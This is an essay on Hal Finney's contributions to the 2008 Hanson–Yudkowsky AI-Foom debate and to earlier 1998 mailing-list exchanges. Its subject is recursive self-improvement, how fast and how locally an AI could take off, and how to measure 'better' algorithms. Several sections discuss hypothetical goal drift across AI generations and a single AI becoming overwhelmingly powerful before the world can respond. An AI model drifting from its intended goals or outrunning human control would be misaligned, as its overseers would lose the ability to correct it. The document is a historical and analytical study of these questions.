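# Hal Finney's comments in the 2008 Hanson–Yudkowsky AI-Foom debate

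## The 2008 debate and Finney's place in it

The AI-Foom debate was a long argument between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, mostly in November and December 2008 on Overcoming Bias, the blog they shared. They disagreed about whether a single artificial intelligence could improve itself so fast that it would overtake the rest of the world. "Foom" is their word for this event, also called a hard takeoff, in which an AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it within hours, days or weeks. In a soft takeoff, ability rises slowly enough for people and rival systems to respond.

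Hal Finney (1956–2014) was a cryptographic programmer who wrote and commented at Overcoming Bias. In its obituary, CoinDesk (2014) described him as the second developer of the encryption program PGP, after Phil Zimmermann, and the Nakamoto Institute's *Hal Finney* page credits him with receiving the first Bitcoin transaction. He had discussed self-improving machines with Hanson and Yudkowsky on a mailing list in 1998. In a December 2008 comment, he asked whether "write a better algorithm" is a well-defined task.

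### How the debate ran

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts, beginning with one by Hanson dated 12 November 2008. Posts came almost daily for a month. The two men answered each other in new posts and in the comments, where any reader could join in. Carl Shulman wrote two guest posts about software copies of human brains, which the debaters called emulations or "ems", and James Miller wrote one called *Billion Dollar Bots*. MIRI, the research institute that published the collection, added a transcript of an in-person debate from 2011, a summary by Kaj Sotala and a later technical report by Yudkowsky.

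Most people read the debate in the book, which is a poor source for Finney's comments. Its chapters end with a selection of comments, nearly all by the main debaters, and a link to the rest. Finney asked his question about algorithms in a comment on Yudkowsky's 1 December post, *Recursive Self-Improvement*. Yudkowsky answered several readers there in one long comment, but the book includes only his answer to Hanson.

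In a post of 18 November, Hanson wrote that he and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, that its impact and risk would be almost unprecedented, and that some people should already be working on how to make it friendly. Hanson expected emulations to come first and Yudkowsky expected hand-written AI, but Hanson called that a modest difference. Their large difference was over the chance that a single hand-written AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put that chance below 1 percent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent.

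### Hanson's case: UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson opened with the business plan of an imaginary firm called UberTool. Companies use tools to make tools, and sometimes these improvements form a circle, as when tool A helps improve tool B, which helps improve C, which helps improve A. UberTool claims to have found an unusually good circle of this kind. It plans to keep its main improvements to itself and use each generation of tools to build the next, until its costs are so low that it can suddenly expand and dominate most industries. Hanson asked his readers to imagine themselves as venture capitalists and consider what would convince them that the firm had even a tiny chance.

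The question has some force because circles of mutual improvement are common. They also tend to run out quickly. Hanson counted at most three in human history that had made a large and lasting change to the growth rate of the world economy.

His real-life candidate for UberTool was the team of Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer best known for inventing the mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would make their own builders more capable, and he had a good idea of what those tools would look like. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. If any small group with the right vision could outpace the rest of the world by improving its own tools, Engelbart's team seemed likely to. But its tools did not make it radically productive, even at improving tools. Engelbart lost most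 of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed.

Hanson did not think Engelbart had missed a crucial idea, or that a trip forward in time to see modern software would have helped him much. He argued that most tools need thousands of small insights besides the few big ones, and that the small ones usually build up across a large community of makers and users. No team can produce them all in private, and a team that draws on the community's insights has trouble keeping its own from leaking back.

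Hanson therefore expected the gains from faster growth to be widely shared. The first form of life seems to have eliminated every rival, but farming and industry spread their gains much more widely, and he attributed the change mainly to information leaking more easily between competitors. Shared standards and trade both help it leak, and a firm that buys its inputs from others also passes on part of its winnings. He saw no reason why one AI, or a small team of them, should escape these pressures when UberTool could not.

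One failed project cannot support all of that. Engelbart's team might have gone further with steadier funding. But Hanson was using the case to argue that anyone who expects an AI to do what no tool-building team has done should explain why the AI would be different.

### Yudkowsky's case: a loop that closes

Yudkowsky begins his account of the difference with Engelbart's mouse, which changed what people could do with their brains but not the brains themselves. An AI, he argues, could change the equivalent of the brain.

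He divided the work behind any solved problem into levels, of which two matter most here. The object level is the particular problem a mind is working on, such as designing a bridge. The metacognitive level is the process that built the mind's own thinking machinery. For humans that process was natural selection; for an AI it is, at first, the programmers. Ask a capable AI to write a chess program and it works at the object level, and when it has finished there is a new chess program and the same old AI. Now ask it for a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories, and suppose that the AI's own memory runs on the old algorithm. It can install the new one in itself. The object-level problem has become a piece of metacognitive work, and the AI that takes on the next problem is a slightly better one. (This is the example Finney picked up.)

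Recursive self-improvement means that an AI improves the abilities it uses to improve itself, so that each gain helps produce the next. Yudkowsky credited the underlying idea of an "intelligence explosion" to the mathematician I. J. Good. In 2008 he wanted to keep the term "recursive self-improvement" narrow, because readers kept telling him that humanity was already improving itself through science and farming. He replied that inventing science does not rewrite anyone's neural circuitry. The term has since broadened, and Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies it even where humans still do almost all of the work.

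*Sustained Strong Recursion* (Yudkowsky, 2008) uses an example from personal finance to show why a closed loop should matter so much. A friend earns $100,000 a year and spends it all. After learning about compound interest, he buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, spends the $500 too, and announces that he is enjoying the power of recursion. But there is no recursion, because he spends the interest instead of reinvesting it. His total earnings after t years are now 100,500t dollars instead of 100,000t, which is still linear growth.

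If y stands for everything he has earned so far, the friend who spends his coupons obeys

dy/dt = A, which gives y = At.

His income A is a constant. However much he has earned in the past, he earns no faster now. An investor who puts the coupons into more bonds obeys

dy/dt = Ay, which gives y = y₀e^(At),

where y₀ is the starting sum. Here the rate of earning depends on what has already piled up, and growth is exponential. (Yudkowsky uses the letter A for both, but in the first equation it is dollars per year and in the second a rate of return.) In his worked case the friend starts with $100,000 in bonds at 5 percent and reinvests 80 percent of the coupons, so the sum grows at 4 percent a year. After fifty years it comes to about $739,000, and coupons that began at $5,000 a year have reached about $37,000. Had he spent them all, they would still be $5,000.

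Yudkowsky also proposed telling the two cases apart by giving the investor an unexpected $10,000 and seeing whether his earning power rises. It does if he habitually invests half of any money he finds, but the income of someone who just owns one bond doesn't change. A man who invests a tenth of a percent of his earnings does have a loop, but it is so weak that any stronger loop would easily outpace it.

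The self-optimizing compiler fails this test. A compiler translates the code that programmers write into code that a machine can run, and an optimizing compiler makes the result run faster without changing what it does. Since a compiler is itself a program, it can compile its own code, which produces a faster compiler. A second pass produces the same compiler again, because the faster version applies the same optimizations in less time. Yudkowsky compared this to buying a single bond.

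He noticed a flaw in the comparison, too. If the compiler normally runs out of time before trying all its optimizations, a faster version would try more of them and speed itself up further. Suppose the first pass makes it 20 percent faster, and each later gain is a fifth of the one before. The total gain then goes from 20 percent to 24 to 24.8, approaching 25. Yudkowsky borrowed the symbol k from nuclear physics for the ratio of each gain to the previous one, which is 0.2 here. If k stays below 1, the total gain is finite however long the process runs. If k is above 1, each gain is larger than the last until something stops the process.

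This gave Yudkowsky an answer to Hanson about Engelbart. He argued that better software removes the labour of typing and retyping, but the hard part of invention happens in brain processes that a mouse does not improve. A tool that seems to make its user 20 percent more productive might add only 2 percent to the kind of thinking that produces better tools. A small team also gets nearly all its technology from outside. If it creates 1 percent of the progress it uses, a 50 percent improvement in its own work speeds up the whole by half a percent. Yudkowsky made these figures up for illustration, but Hanson doubted that the gains were so small. He asked whether Yudkowsky really thought that an office worker with modern computers was only 10 percent more productive than one without, even at creating better computer tools. He also asked why only changes to mental architecture should count as recursive,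 when many past innovations had opened up new things to improve.

Yudkowsky thought a self-improving AI would almost certainly either stall, as the compiler does, or go foom. A gradual rise at a pace convenient for humans would require the difficulty of further improvement to grow at exactly the right rate, and he saw no reason to expect that. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he imagined chip engineers who are themselves software, running on the chips they design. If computer speed doubles after every eighteen months of work in their own time, the first doubling takes eighteen calendar months, the second nine, and the third four and a half, so infinitely many doublings fit into three years. He said that this was not a forecast and that physical limits would stop the process.

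Hanson replied in the comments that economists are familiar with loops of mutually reinforcing growth, that such loops need not produce accelerating growth, and that the model left out what even the simplest standard growth models include. That seems right as far as it goes. A bond pays 5 percent on the millionth dollar just as it did on the first, so the example assumes steady returns, and whether research on one's own mind has steady returns is the point in dispute. Yudkowsky agreed that most AIs would stall. The nearest thing to a real case that either man could point to was Eurisko, a 1980s program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that could modify its own rules of thumb, including the rules for modifying rules. It made some progress and then stalled.

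### How fast, and how local

In the 1 December post, Yudkowsky defined his claim as a "fast, local" increase in capability. He used "fast" to mean weeks or hours rather than years or decades. The textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, similarly defines fast takeoff as happening over days or even hours. A takeoff is local if one project or system gains most of the new power, rather than growth being shared across an economy. Yudkowsky remarked that most critics objected to "fast", while Hanson objected to "local".

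Hanson extrapolated from the arrival of humans, farming and industry, and thought that the next shift in economic growth might take a few years at most and leave the world economy doubling every week to every month. He expected a great many parties to take part in it. Yudkowsky warned that he might be misunderstanding Hanson, but he pictured Hanson's scenario as a large population of specialised AIs that trade knowledge and skills. The gains would spread through a global web of suppliers and partners, and no single member could do much alone.

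Yudkowsky countered that minds built to different designs would find it very hard to trade thoughts. Two AIs that each learn about apples store what they have learned in different internal forms, and in 2008 nobody writing an AI program bought ready-made knowledge to put into it. Improvements to an AI's own code would be even harder to transfer, so they would stay where they were made and compound there. Hanson gave more weight to Cyc, Lenat's later project, whose staff entered common-sense knowledge by hand. Lenat had concluded from Eurisko that AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. Hanson argued that if Lenat was right, a clever design would matter less than a large store of knowledge, and serious AI projects would want to import Cyc's.

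A doubt about speed can lead to a doubt about locality, since a slower process gives rivals more time to notice it, copy it or stop it. On 11 December Yudkowsky wrote that his argument would still hold if a foom took two years. Hanson answered that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a secret for two years may be difficult but is hardly unheard of. Finney's question about the memory algorithm mainly concerns speed, because it is about whether one improvement really leads to the next, and it would arise even for an AI with no rivals.

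## Finney's 1998 questions about machines that design better machines

Ten years before the debate on Overcoming Bias, Finney, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about much the same subject on the Extropians mailing list, an email forum for people optimistic about future technology. Hanson had arranged the discussion because he wanted a critical look at the "singularity", the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge's term for the arrival of superhuman intelligence and the upheaval he expected to follow. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, called it "a point where our old models must be discarded".

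Hanson (1998) recorded in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment on the idea. Thirteen did, including Yudkowsky, and Vinge answered them. From 6 to 20 September 1998, anyone could join the discussion on the list. Finney was invited to comment but wrote no essay, and took part only in the open discussion.

It was hard to keep the discussion on Vinge. In a message of 12 September 1998, Finney recalled that in *Marooned in Realtime*, the Vinge novel where he first met the idea, the singularity seemed to come from technology that joined people into a group mind and to have little to do with AI. Yudkowsky based his own account on an AI he had sketched himself. Hanson (1998) complained that people were now spending their time trying to understand Yudkowsky's concept instead of Vinge's. Yudkowsky (1998) replied that he was asking about a real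 event that would happen to Earth, and that what Vinge had in mind hardly mattered. About two hours later, Finney sent the list his questions about Yudkowsky's version.

### Yudkowsky's seed AI

That version had reached the list on 7 September. In *Human AI to superhuman*, Yudkowsky (1998) answered the philosopher Max More, who doubted that human-level AI would quickly turn into superintelligence. He imagined a "seed AI", a program that rewrites its own code. Its intelligence depends on its computing power and on how efficiently it uses that power, and it can raise that efficiency by optimising its code. This was an early version of the loop Yudkowsky later called recursive self-improvement.

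The message came from a longer essay, *Singularity Analysis*, in which Yudkowsky (1998) defined a "Transcend Point" at which each gain in intelligence leads to another at least as large, or large enough to keep the process going. In 2008 he would express a similar condition with the letter k. He thought an AI short of that point would stall, most likely because it could tune its parts but didn't understand its own architecture. Once it did, he expected a "sharp snap upwards" that would pass the human level without stopping.

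Hanson asked what this rested on, if not on comparisons with other kinds of intelligence that have grown. Yudkowsky (1998) answered that there was no comparable case in nature. He wrote that evolution improving humans is "A" optimising "B", whereas a seed AI is "C" optimising "C". Hanson (1998) replied that cultures choose what to teach their young and so change themselves, which makes them as self-enhancing as anyone could want. He also doubted that AI progress came from a few big insights. If it did, someone could write them on a single page, and anyone who understood it would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone alive.

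### "Better at what?"

Finney left the speed of the process aside at first and asked whether it had a direction. Finney (1998), in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, described a machine that designs a better machine, which designs a better one still. "But better at what?" It can't be only better at designing the next machine. If machine 1 is good because it designed machine 2, and machine 2 is good because it designed machine 3, the whole line might be good at nothing else. Finney wanted some objective test that would rank one design above another. (His 2008 question about algorithms is a narrower form of this one.)

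Finney thought ordinary IQ tests would be good enough at first, since a machine with a higher score would probably also design better successors. But he doubted that selecting for IQ was the fastest route. In Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle's stories about aliens called Moties, the Browns are idiot-savant engineers who design and build very quickly. A Brown might do badly on an IQ test and still be ideal for designing new AIs with even more extreme talents. A machine choosing among possible successors therefore has to decide which skills to keep and strengthen, such as the general ability measured by IQ tests or the engineering speed of the Browns.

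IQ tests also stop being useful once the machines answer every question correctly. The machines then have to write harder tests for the next generation, and Finney asked how they could do this reliably: "How can I judge an intelligence which is greater than my own?" He suggested taking problems he could solve in a week and looking for a mind that could solve them in a day, but that measures only speed. More intelligent people also seemed to him to understand things more deeply and to deal intuitively with problems that others cannot handle at all. A test limited to problems the examiner can solve would not measure those abilities.

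Another list member, Joe Dees (1998), replied the same evening that one could rank minds by the accuracy of their internal models of the world. The only difficulty he saw was that nobody has a perfect model to compare them with. That seems manageable, because checking a forecast against what happens doesn't require a perfect model. Ranking minds this way would not settle what to do about the Browns, who might be poor forecasters despite building superbly.

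### A new machine each time

Finney next objected, among "a couple of other minor points", that these machines are not self-improving. Each one designs a new machine that differs from itself, and if the architecture changes substantially, the old machine's identity probably does not carry over, so the result is a series of separate individuals.

Finney thought this worsened the problem of goal drift, a gradual change in what the machines are trying to achieve. He credited the point to Yudkowsky. If each machine is a new individual that its creators understand poorly, they may not notice that its aims differ slightly from theirs. It then builds a successor to suit its own aims, and the differences add up. Finney imagined one machine in the line taking up a pastime of its own and turning its successors' talents to "the superhuman equivalent of inventing anagrams".

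Goal drift also makes the metric problem worse. A machine whose goal had drifted to anagrams would choose successors for their skill at anagrams, so every generation would be an improvement by the machine's own test.

### A ceiling on search

Finney ended by suggesting that the idea of ever-increasing superintelligence might be incoherent. Perhaps intelligence is just searching through possible solutions. Brains are only moderately good at this, and more intelligent people search more efficiently. Machines could then surpass human genius, but they would soon meet problems in which the number of possibilities grows exponentially, so ten times the computing power would bring only a modest improvement.

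Some invented numbers illustrate the argument. Suppose a machine solves problems by looking ahead and has ten options at every step. To look d steps ahead it must examine

N = 10^d

possibilities, so the depth it can reach is d = log₁₀ N. With time to examine a million possibilities, it sees six steps ahead. Ten times the computing power buys a seventh step, and a million times the power buys only six more. If computing power doubles every two years, a tenfold increase takes a little over six and a half years. Hardware that improves exponentially would then add one step of lookahead every six and a half years or so.

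In this example the machine keeps improving, but each step takes ten times as much work as the last. Better methods can reduce this work. If the machine could safely discard seven of every ten options at each step, the same million examinations would let it see twelve steps ahead instead of six, and each further step would triple the work. It is also not obvious how much each extra step helps. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky cited the chess computer Deep Thought as evidence that enough brute force in a simple search can produce a qualitative improvement.

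With ten options at each step, a seed AI on fixed hardware must make its search ten times as efficient to look one step further ahead. If it is to keep improving this way, looking that one step further must help it find the next tenfold gain in efficiency.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky (1998) replied point by point the next day, 12 September. He wrote that a superintelligence "is defined by its capability to remake the world", and that anyone who could say exactly what one is could build it. He mentioned Marvin, the robot in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* who has a brain the size of a planet and spends his time opening doors, and asked who would care whether an AI like that counted as superintelligent.

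This definition would let people recognise a superintelligence once it had acted, but would not help a machine choose between two designs for its next version, because the machine can't test each design by having it remake the world.

Yudkowsky had a better answer to that problem. He had already noticed the circularity, and quoted his own earlier work on the difficulty of measuring how efficiently an AI enhances itself. He argued that a seed AI redesigns itself one module at a time rather than designing whole new AIs, and that a module can have a simple test, such as its speed, the depth of its search or its performance on a toy problem. A new chess module, for example, can be tested by whether it beats IBM's Deep Blue. The AI as a whole is then as good as its ability to redesign modules, which Yudkowsky argued was not circular because the modules themselves are tested on something else.

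This works for a single module, and it partly answers Finney's worry about judging a greater mind, since a weak chess player can still see who won. It is less convincing for the whole machine. A better chess module may make the machine worse overall if it takes memory from the planning module, and to judge that, the AI has to compare designs for an entire mind.

Discussing the Browns, Yudkowsky said he expected the first AIs to be rather extreme specialists in computer programming. He acknowledged that they might go down a dead end, but said they could not get stuck because they could always retrace their path. But a machine will turn back only if it can detect the dead end, which requires the kind of metric Finney was asking about.

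Yudkowsky answered the question of who could judge a superior intelligence by saying that it would judge itself. He asked when Einstein had last consulted a college dropout about his cognitive capabilities. Einstein may never have done so, but physicists tested relativity's predictions rather than relying on his opinion of his own mind.

He also used the module-by-module method to answer Finney's point about new individuals. He thought designing a new generation from scratch would take at least as much intelligence as the original human designers had, so the AI would not do it early on. This is a good answer for the early stages. But in his own scenario the snap upwards comes when the AI understands its architecture, and he wrote in *Singularity Analysis* that such an AI could write new architectures "or outright better AIs". Finney's objection applied to substantial architectural changes,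 so it becomes relevant just as the takeoff begins.

Yudkowsky had less of an answer on goal drift. The rule would be "Hands Off The Goal System", at least at first, and once the AI had passed human intelligence, people would have to rely on it not to make such dumb mistakes. Drift worried him little because in 1998 he did not expect a superintelligence to keep goals that humans had arbitrarily chosen. In *Singularity Analysis* he argued that such goals would give way to rational ones as the AI grew smarter. He gave an 85 percent chance that, for any seed AI humans could design, this would become certain above some level of intelligence. On that view, some drift away from the original goals would be an improvement. By 2004 he thought a friendly AI would need, among other things, to keep something fixed in its self-modifying goal system, which is much closer to Finney's concern.

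Yudkowsky's weakest answer was to Finney's question about a possible ceiling on intelligence. He identified it as "Zone Barrier #12" from his list of reasons why superintelligences might leave the human world more or less alone. In that list he had called a basic upper limit on intelligence "not plausible", partly because he could think of dozens of fun things to do with lots of computing power. Finney had asked how much more problem-solving that power would make possible, not whether it would have uses.

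Yudkowsky added that quantum computers should, in theory, be able to handle exponential search problems. This is too optimistic for search in general, because even the best possible quantum method takes about √N operations to find one item among N with no structure to guide it. In the example with ten options, ten times the computing power would then extend the search by two steps instead of one. Yudkowsky thought the real question was whether a superintelligence would find anything interesting to search for, since it might conclude that no goal has any value and stop.

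### Finney and Hanson on the timing of growth

Four days before he raised the possibility of a ceiling, Finney had been more hopeful about what computing power could do. Hanson accepted that superhuman AI might well appear eventually, but he objected to Vinge's timing. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, said Vinge expected within a few years what most people thought possible over a billion years. He took Vinge to mean that progress speeds up as the processors behind it get faster, and he saw two problems with this. From a hundred thousand years ago until about a century ago, progress had sped up greatly although human brains ran no faster. Over the last century, computers had become far faster without much effect on the rate of progress.

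Finney (1998), in *Re: Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, doubted that Vinge had such a simple relationship in mind. Computers would speed up progress by running simulations that were faster, larger and more detailed than any a human mind could manage. Primitive simulations would presumably make little difference until they passed some threshold, which would explain why the computers of the time had not changed the growth figures.

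He then compared total computing power with total human brainpower. If computing power kept growing with the economy and with Moore's law, the regular doubling of what chips can do, computers would provide most of the combined total within a few decades. Finney found it plausible that if computers also had problem-solving methods as good as people's, and came to have thousands, then millions, then billions of times as much power as all human brains, problem-solving ability would increase by a similar factor.

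This is hard to reconcile with his message of 11 September, in which ten times the computing power gave only a modest improvement. He hedged both statements, and they can both be true if they refer to different things. With a billion times the computing power, the machines in the earlier example could solve a billion times as many problems of the same difficulty, but could look only nine steps further into any one of them.

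Finney also suspected that economic growth might be the wrong measure. Because people are conservative and have a lot of old technology installed, laboratories might produce ideas far faster than society could absorb them. He called the result "social shear", in which some people push ahead as fast as they can, others hang back, and others try to hold society together. He added that in materials, "shear strain often resolves itself catastrophically".

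Hanson (1998) answered within hours. He wrote that without a fairly direct link between processor speed and growth, it was not at all obvious that powerful computers would produce the very rapid growth Vinge described. Even if total computing power was what mattered, and it kept growing at its present rate while coming to dominate the economy, the economy might double every two years, and he was not sure that was fast enough for Vinge. On social shear, he replied that people had always had far more ideas than they could put into practice, and that the rate at which society absorbed change had long limited growth. This last point supports Finney in one respect, because if absorption is the limit, ideas could come much faster without raising measured growth.

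A two-year doubling would still be a drastic change. In his paper on long-term growth, which he summarised on his page *The Economics of Science Fiction*, Hanson put the economy's current doubling time at 15 years. He thought it might shift within 50 years to between one month and four years. Later that September Finney cited this work as evidence for some kind of singularity, but warned that it was hard to give such a trend much credence without a model of why the shifts occur. He suggested that a two-year doubling might mean an economy dominated by computing power. In *Singularity: The Trendline Argument*, Hanson (1998) called the trend the strongest case he had heard for anything like a singularity, and tried to explain why such a shift might occur. He proposed that growth was limited by how fast the number of workers could grow, and that AIs or uploaded minds would remove that limit.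 If better hardware then became the main way to make workers more productive, the economy would grow as fast as hardware improved.

Finney returned to the question of absorption six years later, when Hanson published a new essay on the next great jump in growth. In *Robin Hanson: The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Finney (2004) mentioned alongside it Hanson's earlier conclusion that the world economy takes a long time to absorb even a technology as widely useful as the computer.

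## Finney's 2008 questions about recursive self-improvement, and the replies

*Recursive Self-Improvement*, the post that Finney answered, puts three levels of thinking between the metacognitive level and the object level. The cognitive level is the work that a mind's built-in circuitry does. People are mostly unaware of this work, and don't know, for example, how their visual cortex lets them see. Metaknowledge is knowledge about how to find things out, such as scientific method. Knowledge is what people have found out, such as how gravity works. At the object level, they use that knowledge to do things such as build a bridge.

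Yudkowsky saw history as a one-way flow down this list. Natural selection produced brains, brains produced knowledge, and knowledge helped produce more knowledge, but nobody used any of it to redesign the brain. A self-improving AI would connect the bottom of the list to the top. He thought trends from before that connection were a poor guide to what would follow, and compared relying on them to predicting how a compressed gas behaves after it has become a black hole.

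Yudkowsky then claimed that a process that feeds back into itself like this "should either flatline or blow up". Readers on the forum LessWrong later went back through his posts in order, and the rerun of *Recursive Self-Improvement* described the chance of progress at a human pace as "unbelievably low".

In a comment under *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky put the folding into symbols. Let y be a system's ability, and suppose at first that it depends only on how long outside engineers have worked on it:

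y = F(t).

If the system does the engineering itself, its rate of improvement depends on the ability it already has:

dy/dt = F(y).

One of his examples was F(t) = t². With the loop closed, this becomes dy/dt = y², which gives y = 1/(C − t), where C depends on the starting point. Ability becomes infinite when t reaches C. He added that a process with flat or bounded output could stay at a bottleneck for a billion years.

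Outcomes between these two are possible, though. If F(y) = √y and ability starts at 1, then y = (1 + t/2)², so ability keeps doubling but each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before. A thousandfold gain takes about 74 times as long as the first doubling. That is three days if the first doubling takes an hour, six years if it takes a month, and most of a lifetime if it takes a year. Yudkowsky later restated his claim as a prediction that an AI's progress would fall outside the human timescale, either too slow to matter or too fast to follow, but the equation alone doesn't show that.

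It also treats ability as a single quantity, y. Finney's comment asks, in effect, what that quantity is in Yudkowsky's own example.

### What Finney asked

Finney asked about one sentence of the post: "Write a better algorithm than X for storing, associating to, and retrieving memories." He wanted to know whether this was a well-defined task, and by what measure the new algorithm would be better. Some copies of the thread leave out the commenters' names, but Yudkowsky quoted this comment under Finney's name when he replied.

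An algorithm might store memories better but retrieve them worse, or give better answers but take longer. Programmers often face such trade-offs. For example, an index makes a database faster to search but slower to add to, because every new record must also be added to the index. If a new algorithm beats X on every measure, the AI can install it. Otherwise, "better" has no meaning until someone decides how much each measure counts. This is the 1998 question, "better at what?", applied to one component instead of a whole machine.

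Finney next asked what happens if the AI works on the algorithm for a while and admits that it can't see a way to improve it. He wrote software professionally, and said there were few standard algorithms he would expect to improve significantly. Sorting is a good example. Any method that sorts a million items only by comparing pairs of them needs at least about 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort, which John von Neumann devised in 1945, needs at most about 19 million, so a superintelligence could save at most 2 or 3 percent of the comparisons.

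That limit applies to a textbook problem that people had studied for decades. In 2008 nobody had written the memory system of a human-level AI, and the first one to work would probably leave plenty of room for improvement. So Finney's experience is good evidence that some components can be improved only a little, but weaker evidence that this is true of the memory system.

He was also unsure where the difficulty was supposed to lie. The AI might know exactly how to measure "better", he suggested, or this kind of memory might belong to the "deep dark hidden algorithmic depths of our mind", and the hard part might be finding out how it works at all. He asked whether, once someone had done that, any moderately smart AI or human could improve it mechanically, or whether it would take a super-genius AI that could improve almost any algorithm a human had designed.

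The answer greatly affects the takeoff. If refinement is mechanical, the human programmers can do much of it themselves, perhaps before the AI gets a chance, and the AI gains little by taking over. If refinement takes a super-genius, the AI must already be one before it can start improving itself into one. Yudkowsky needs a middle case in which an AI that can read its own code finds improvements that its programmers would miss or find much more slowly. That is quite possible, but the memory example doesn't establish it.

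Finney's last question was whether success would lead to a cycle of self-improvement at all. He suggested that the AI might be like the optimizing compiler, speeding up its database operations without becoming "fundamentally any smarter".

Suppose an AI spends 10 percent of its design time retrieving memories. An algorithm that halves retrieval time shortens the whole job by 5 percent, and even instant retrieval would shorten it by only 10 percent. Better retrieval could do more if it changed what the AI remembered, such as by recalling an old proof that solves a new problem. Yudkowsky's example includes "associating to" memories as well as storing them, so he may have had something like this in mind. But then the AI needs a test for good associations, which is much harder to write than a test for speed.

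### Yudkowsky's answer: a price for everything

In his reply, Yudkowsky quoted Finney only as far as the question about a metric, and that is the question he answered.

He expected a reasonably sophisticated "Friendly AI", his term for an AI built to have goals that are good for people, to contain something like an internal economy with expected utilons as its common currency. A utilon is an imagined unit for comparing the value of different outcomes, and "expected" means that the agent weights each outcome by its probability. If the memory system gets any computer time, the AI must already have beliefs about why remembering is useful and which other tasks it helps. The AI would therefore know what the memory system's code was for before it tried to improve it.

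Some invented numbers make the proposal easier to judge. Say a new algorithm is 5 points more accurate than the old one but 10 milliseconds slower. A point of accuracy is worth 1 utilon, and each millisecond of delay costs c utilons. The change in value per retrieval is

5 × 1 − 10 × c.

If c is 0.4, the new algorithm gains 1 utilon and the AI should install it. If c is 0.6, the new algorithm loses 1 utilon and the AI should keep the old one. At 0.5, the two are equal. The AI might also keep both, using the slow one to plan a week's work and the fast one to steer a car.

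This is a good answer to Finney's cases of mixed results, because an agent that can value accuracy and delay in the same unit can compare any two algorithms, however many measures they differ on.

But to know that a millisecond of delay subtracts 0.4 utilons and not 0.6, the AI must work out how delay affects every task that uses memory, and a fairly small mistake reverses the decision. Better memory may also help the AI find its next improvement. If so, a point of accuracy is worth more than 1 utilon, perhaps far more. The AI can't set that value without a view on whether its gains will compound, which is what Finney wanted to know at the end of his comment.

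The utilons don't make the gains compound either. At 1 utilon per retrieval and a million retrievals a day, the new algorithm yields a constant million utilons a day, like the fixed interest on a single bond.

Yudkowsky conceded that an AI without insight into what its code was for would find it harder to rewrite itself, and that human programmers would probably do most of the work of developing it. So there is a stage at which the AI contributes little to its own improvement and progress runs at roughly the speed of the humans. His reply doesn't say how long this stage would last or what would end it.

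### Other replies: learned skills, spare parts and speed

Another commenter, James Andrix, replied as a fellow programmer that Finney must at some point have improved a program and decided for himself which trade-offs to make. Andrix thought people should assume that a superhuman AI would be at least as good at this. That is a fair assumption about a superhuman AI, but Finney's doubt was about how an AI becomes superhuman.

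Andrix also couldn't think of any broad program he would call unimprovable. An AI might fail to improve one algorithm on one attempt, but if it declared itself perfectly optimised, he expected people to call it broken. He compared such an AI to Eurisko, Lenat's self-modifying program. A reader named Douglas objected that, as he understood it, Eurisko never gave up and Lenat just got bored of babysitting it. Andrix said he was going by Yudkowsky's description.

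His most interesting suggestion was that an AI could turn anything it learned into code. If it learned to recognise breeds of dog, it could trace how it did so and write a dedicated routine for the job, probably removing some inefficiency left by the general learning method. Humans can't do this because they have no access to their own algorithms. With dogs, this resembles the compiler example, because the AI recognises the same breeds faster. But Andrix pointed out that the AI could do it with every piece of knowledge, including how to program. A more efficient routine for programming would help it find further savings, though the gain would still have to be large enough to keep the process going.

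A commenter named Drucker doubted that the AI in the example could switch to a better memory algorithm and still work, even if it had one. He thought that changing how an AI retrieves objects would probably break it unless it was built from cleanly separated modules, and that such systems would be too inefficient for an early AI. Other readers replied that telephone switches and network routers routinely replace parts of their software while running. Yudkowsky agreed that plenty of software allows modular upgrades, and added that an AI with insight into its own algorithms would not make changes by random testing. He conceded that a badly written AI without that insight would get much less out of self-improvement and would probably "stay inert".

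Readers also argued over whether a faster mind is a smarter one. One pointed out that intelligence tests have time limits, and that a faster machine can try more possible solutions. Another wrote that halving the speed of an AI's processor would certainly make the AI slower, but he did not see why it would make it less intelligent.

The debate produced some evidence on this from chip design. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky had guessed that Intel's engineers would lose little speed if they had to use ten-year-old computers. A commenter named Jed, who had worked at Intel, replied that more computing power did lead to faster progress there, probably in roughly direct proportion. He estimated that with computers from ten years in the future, Intel could run its design cycles hundreds of times faster. He guessed that it would use the extra speed to experiment with much more radical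 designs, and so would develop better chips as well as developing them sooner.

This is evidence against a sharp distinction between being faster and being smarter. But Jed also assumed that manufacturing, which limited how many transistors a chip could hold, would not speed up, because much of it depended on physical experiments. Yudkowsky thanked him and said he had not known that chip makers relied so heavily on physics simulations.

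### Goetz and diminishing returns

Phil Goetz, a frequent commenter in the debate, made a different objection in the same thread. He argued that knowledge feeds on itself only while it keeps spreading into new fields. In a single field, such as curing cancer or making faster chips, he said, returns are logarithmic, so steady output requires exponentially growing resources. He thought an AI that kept studying how to improve itself would run into the same problem.

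Suppose an AI does its own research in a closed loop, and that it takes 1,000 units of research to reach an ability of 3, 10,000 to reach 4, and 100,000 to reach 5. The AI does 3 units a day when its ability is 3, 4 units when it is 4, and so on. Going from 3 to 4 takes 9,000 units, or about six to eight years. Going from 4 to 5 takes 90,000 units, or about fifty to sixty years. Progress slows drastically even though each gain speeds up the research that leads to the next one.

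An AI could face these diminishing returns even with a perfect metric, or fail to recognise the many easy improvements in its field because it lacked one. Finney's worry about running out of improvements is close to Goetz's point, but most of Finney's comment is about what improvement means.

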